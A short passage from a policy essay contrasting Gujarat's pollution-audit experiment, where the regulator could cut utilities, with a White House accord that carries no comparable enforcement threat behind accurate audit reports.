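Gujarat's plants also had a reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator was closely involved in the study from the start. The White House accord carries no such threat, so a company could carry on as before even after an accurate report, unless the board acted on the report or someone published it.
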